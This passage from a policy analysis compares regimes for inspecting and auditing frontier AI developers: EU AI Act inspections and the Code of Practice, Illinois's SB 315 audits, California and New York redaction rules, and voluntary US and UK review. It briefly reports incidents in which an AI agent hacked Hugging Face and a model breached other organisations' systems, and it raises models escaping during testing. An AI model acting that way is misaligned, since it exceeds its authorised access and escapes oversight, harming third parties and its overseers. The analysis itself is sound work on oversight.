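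Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The regulation holds the outside experts to these duties and to the treaty rule on business secrets that binds EU officials. Neither rule carries the kind of prison sentence that FDA staff face, although national law might.

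The regulation has no cooling-off period for the experts. They must stay independent during their appointment, but could join a rival developer the day after it ends, as long as they keep what they learned secret. The rules are stricter for a developer's outside lawyers and technical advisers. If the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the Act, named advisers can read the unredacted evidence, which may include other companies' secrets, but the developer's staff can't. For three years after the investigation, those advisers must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or one of its competitors. An expert who has studied a training method seems at least as risky as a lawyer who has read about it, so experts should also have to report new jobs.

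A company that wants to keep evidence confidential may have to justify its claim for each document. The Commission may treat any document without a justification as non-confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object, after which the Commission can order disclosure. The regulation doesn't provide for a Hearing Officer like the one in competition cases, so a company that still disagrees has to go to the EU courts.

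The experts also get no right to publish. METR, by contrast, could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic and disclose that evidence was missing. A compulsory inspection could be much more thorough and still leave the public knowing less, unless the Commission chose to publish the findings.

### Information requests since August

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

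The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models if necessary (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the office had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

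These are all uses of the power to ask questions. As far as the public knows, the power to inspect a model itself remains untested, and it may not cover the cases that prompted the questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that the exemption covers an unreleased model in a test environment. The Commission could reply that the test was no longer confined to a laboratory once the agent reached another company's servers. If the developer's reading were accepted, inspectors would lose access at the stage where Apollo thinks severe risks can first appear.

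### What the Code of Practice asks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta hasn't. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way, and Christoph notes they can expect more requests for information.

Signatories promise to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators assess them too. A signatory can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or if it searched early and found no suitable evaluator. After release, signatories also give some evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

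Signatories also promise not to train on evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators must meet certain conditions, such as following the developer's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities. The ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce against a developer that chose a different evaluator next time.

Developers could often rely on the exception for failed searches, because qualified evaluators are scarce and the developers do the searching themselves. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop in July 2026 at which the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Public scores would make it harder for a developer to claim that no suitable evaluator exists, or to present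 a friendly consultant as independent.

The Office plans another workshop for January 2027, on evaluators who work inside developers. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the workshop will cover who should settle disputes over access, when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI settled these matters by contract with evaluators who wanted access.

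The AI Act also applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which bans retaliation, to people who report breaches of the Act, including employees. The AI Office has set up a tool for reporting breaches.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Its audit rule applies to companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 2028, each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping control. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework and meets the Act's other publication duties.

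The auditor must be competent and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. These rules would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but not one that hoped to be hired again the next year.

Auditors can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict note-taking, copying and removal of documents. The Act doesn't specify limits on these restrictions. British hospital groups had to go to a tribunal to win the right to take full notes in a data room. An Illinois auditor who can't take adequate notes has no equivalent body to complain to. The EU's regulation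 is better here because it forbids constraints that would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

The Act mentions materials but not interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents and nobody to question can't get anything done. SB 315 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach to the state, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The outside auditor isn't on that list, so employees who want this protection have to report to someone who is.

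The audit report must describe any important deviations from the Act and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report within 30 days, but may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must explain each type of redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

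Under the Illinois Act, the auditor sees the developer's secrets, but the state gets the same redacted report as the public. The developer may make those redactions even if the attorney general asks to see the report. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, but they didn't give it a right to one. In drug regulation, by contrast, the FDA itself sees the secrets and only the public gets an edited account.

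| | EU inspection under Article 92 | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspectors | The Commission | The developer |
| What they check | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks from the model | Whether the developer keeps to its own framework and the Act's rules on it |
| Who sets the working conditions | The Commission | The developer |
| Who receives the full findings | The Commission | The developer |
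| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in Illinois for a first violation. The Illinois penalty is too small to deter a large developer by itself. The audit could still have some effect, because the auditor signs a public report and customers or investors may react to a bad one. But the audit can't show that a model is safe, because a developer could pass by fully following a weak framework.

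### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also require large developers to publish safety frameworks. DLA Piper (2026) describes all three state laws as very similar except for the audit. SB 53 lets developers redact for the same reasons as the Illinois law, and likewise requires them to describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. New York's law follows the same pattern.

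Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that neither California nor New York has an equivalent to the Illinois audit. If a developer in those states says it removed two pages to protect a trade secret, readers have no independent confirmation that the pages contained one. The Illinois auditor sees such pages unredacted and can at least take them into account.

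*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a first step. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can check. The report accepts that California needs a stronger system for checking that evidence.

According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, two new California laws will set standards for AI auditors and create a state register, and only registered auditors may offer AI audits. Virginia is studying a licence for auditors. Registration could deter evaluators from leaking secrets or approving bad work if the state can strike them off for it, as lawyers can be struck off.

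### Voluntary review in Washington and London

The US government has had access to several frontier models before their public release, but always by agreement. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A presidential order of 2 June called for a framework under which developers could give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that the framework isn't a licensing requirement, but the government used export controls against Anthropic's models the same month, so developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the framework was.

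The White House finished the framework by 1 August and decided not to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and other companies on 4 August. The officials mostly left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Stan's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026).

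More than 25 organisations, from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to release the White House's AI framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secret rules favour the largest companies, and that Congress needs to see the framework before writing its own. The letter accepts that the government may have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. This exception is sensible, since publishing the test questions would spoil them. The government could still publish which models qualify, what officials can examine and how a developer can appeal without revealing trade secrets.

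The criminal statute on trade secrets that binds FDA staff, 18 U.S.C. 1905, applies to federal employees in general. Officials who leaked a developer's secrets would therefore face a strong penalty even under a voluntary scheme. However, the United States has no general power to make a developer disclose those secrets.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate White House accord. It had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety monitoring team by 31 December 2026. By the end of January, they are to have minimum standards for technical controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline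 for finishing their work.

The accord sets a December deadline for hiring an auditor but doesn't specify what the auditor must be allowed to see or publish, so a company could meet it by signing any audit contract. SB 315 specifies both what the auditor must be able to read and what the report must contain. The accord applies a year earlier, and companies could use that year to try out methods before the Illinois audits begin.

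Britain also relies on developers' consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI safety institute. Some in Britain feared that only the US government would get to review frontier models. On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside group that had examined the incidents at OpenAI. A developer may have good reasons to refuse an inspector, such as duplicated work or security concerns, but if it can also choose the replacement, the public can't tell whether it refused for those reasons or because it wanted an easier examination.

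### Governments as holders of model secrets

The main argument for compulsory access is that voluntary access tends to end when it becomes inconvenient for developers. The AI Office had to send formal requests because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't volunteered enough. Voluntary schemes also miss developers that never invite outside evaluators. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties still rely on developers' own declarations. They want the Commission to proceed to evaluations and, if necessary, fines, and to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

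Developers can reasonably answer that a government is one more place from which their secrets could leak. The EMA's staff had a duty of secrecy, but this didn't stop hackers from breaking into the agency in December 2020 and taking documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the documents later appeared online, and the agency said that the hackers had altered some of these before they were posted.

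The danger grows with the number of copies. Suppose each organisation that holds a model's weights has a 2% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year. If ten governments hold copies as well as the developer, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{11}\approx 20\%$$

If a single regulator held every developer's secrets, there would be fewer copies of them, but one break-in could expose them all. The regulator could reduce the damage by keeping each developer's files separate and assigning different staff to each, as METR does.

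Inspectors can avoid most of this problem for model weights by leaving them where they are. The EU's regulation lets the Commission ask for access to the computers that host a model, so its experts can run their tests there. Illinois goes further and keeps almost everything out of the government's hands, but this means the state can't check what its auditors saw. Leaving the weights in place doesn't protect training methods, which an official can remember. A developer may also worry about how a government will use its secrets, even if they never leak. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force behind the White House deadlines, and an intelligence agency has obvious uses for a model that is good at hacking.

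The shortage of experts may limit governments more than the law does. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the team that built the model. Christoph says the AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. He cites Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that the Commission has faced criticism at home over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

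The independence rules make the shortage worse. METR, Apollo and Transluce have some of the most relevant experience, but they gained it under agreements with developers in the 12 months that the Commission must consider. If the Commission disqualified every evaluator with such an agreement, it would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. The regulation only requires it to take these relationships into account. It could therefore appoint such an evaluator to inspect a different developer, or it could publish the connection and explain the choice, as the FDA does when it grants a waiver to an adviser.
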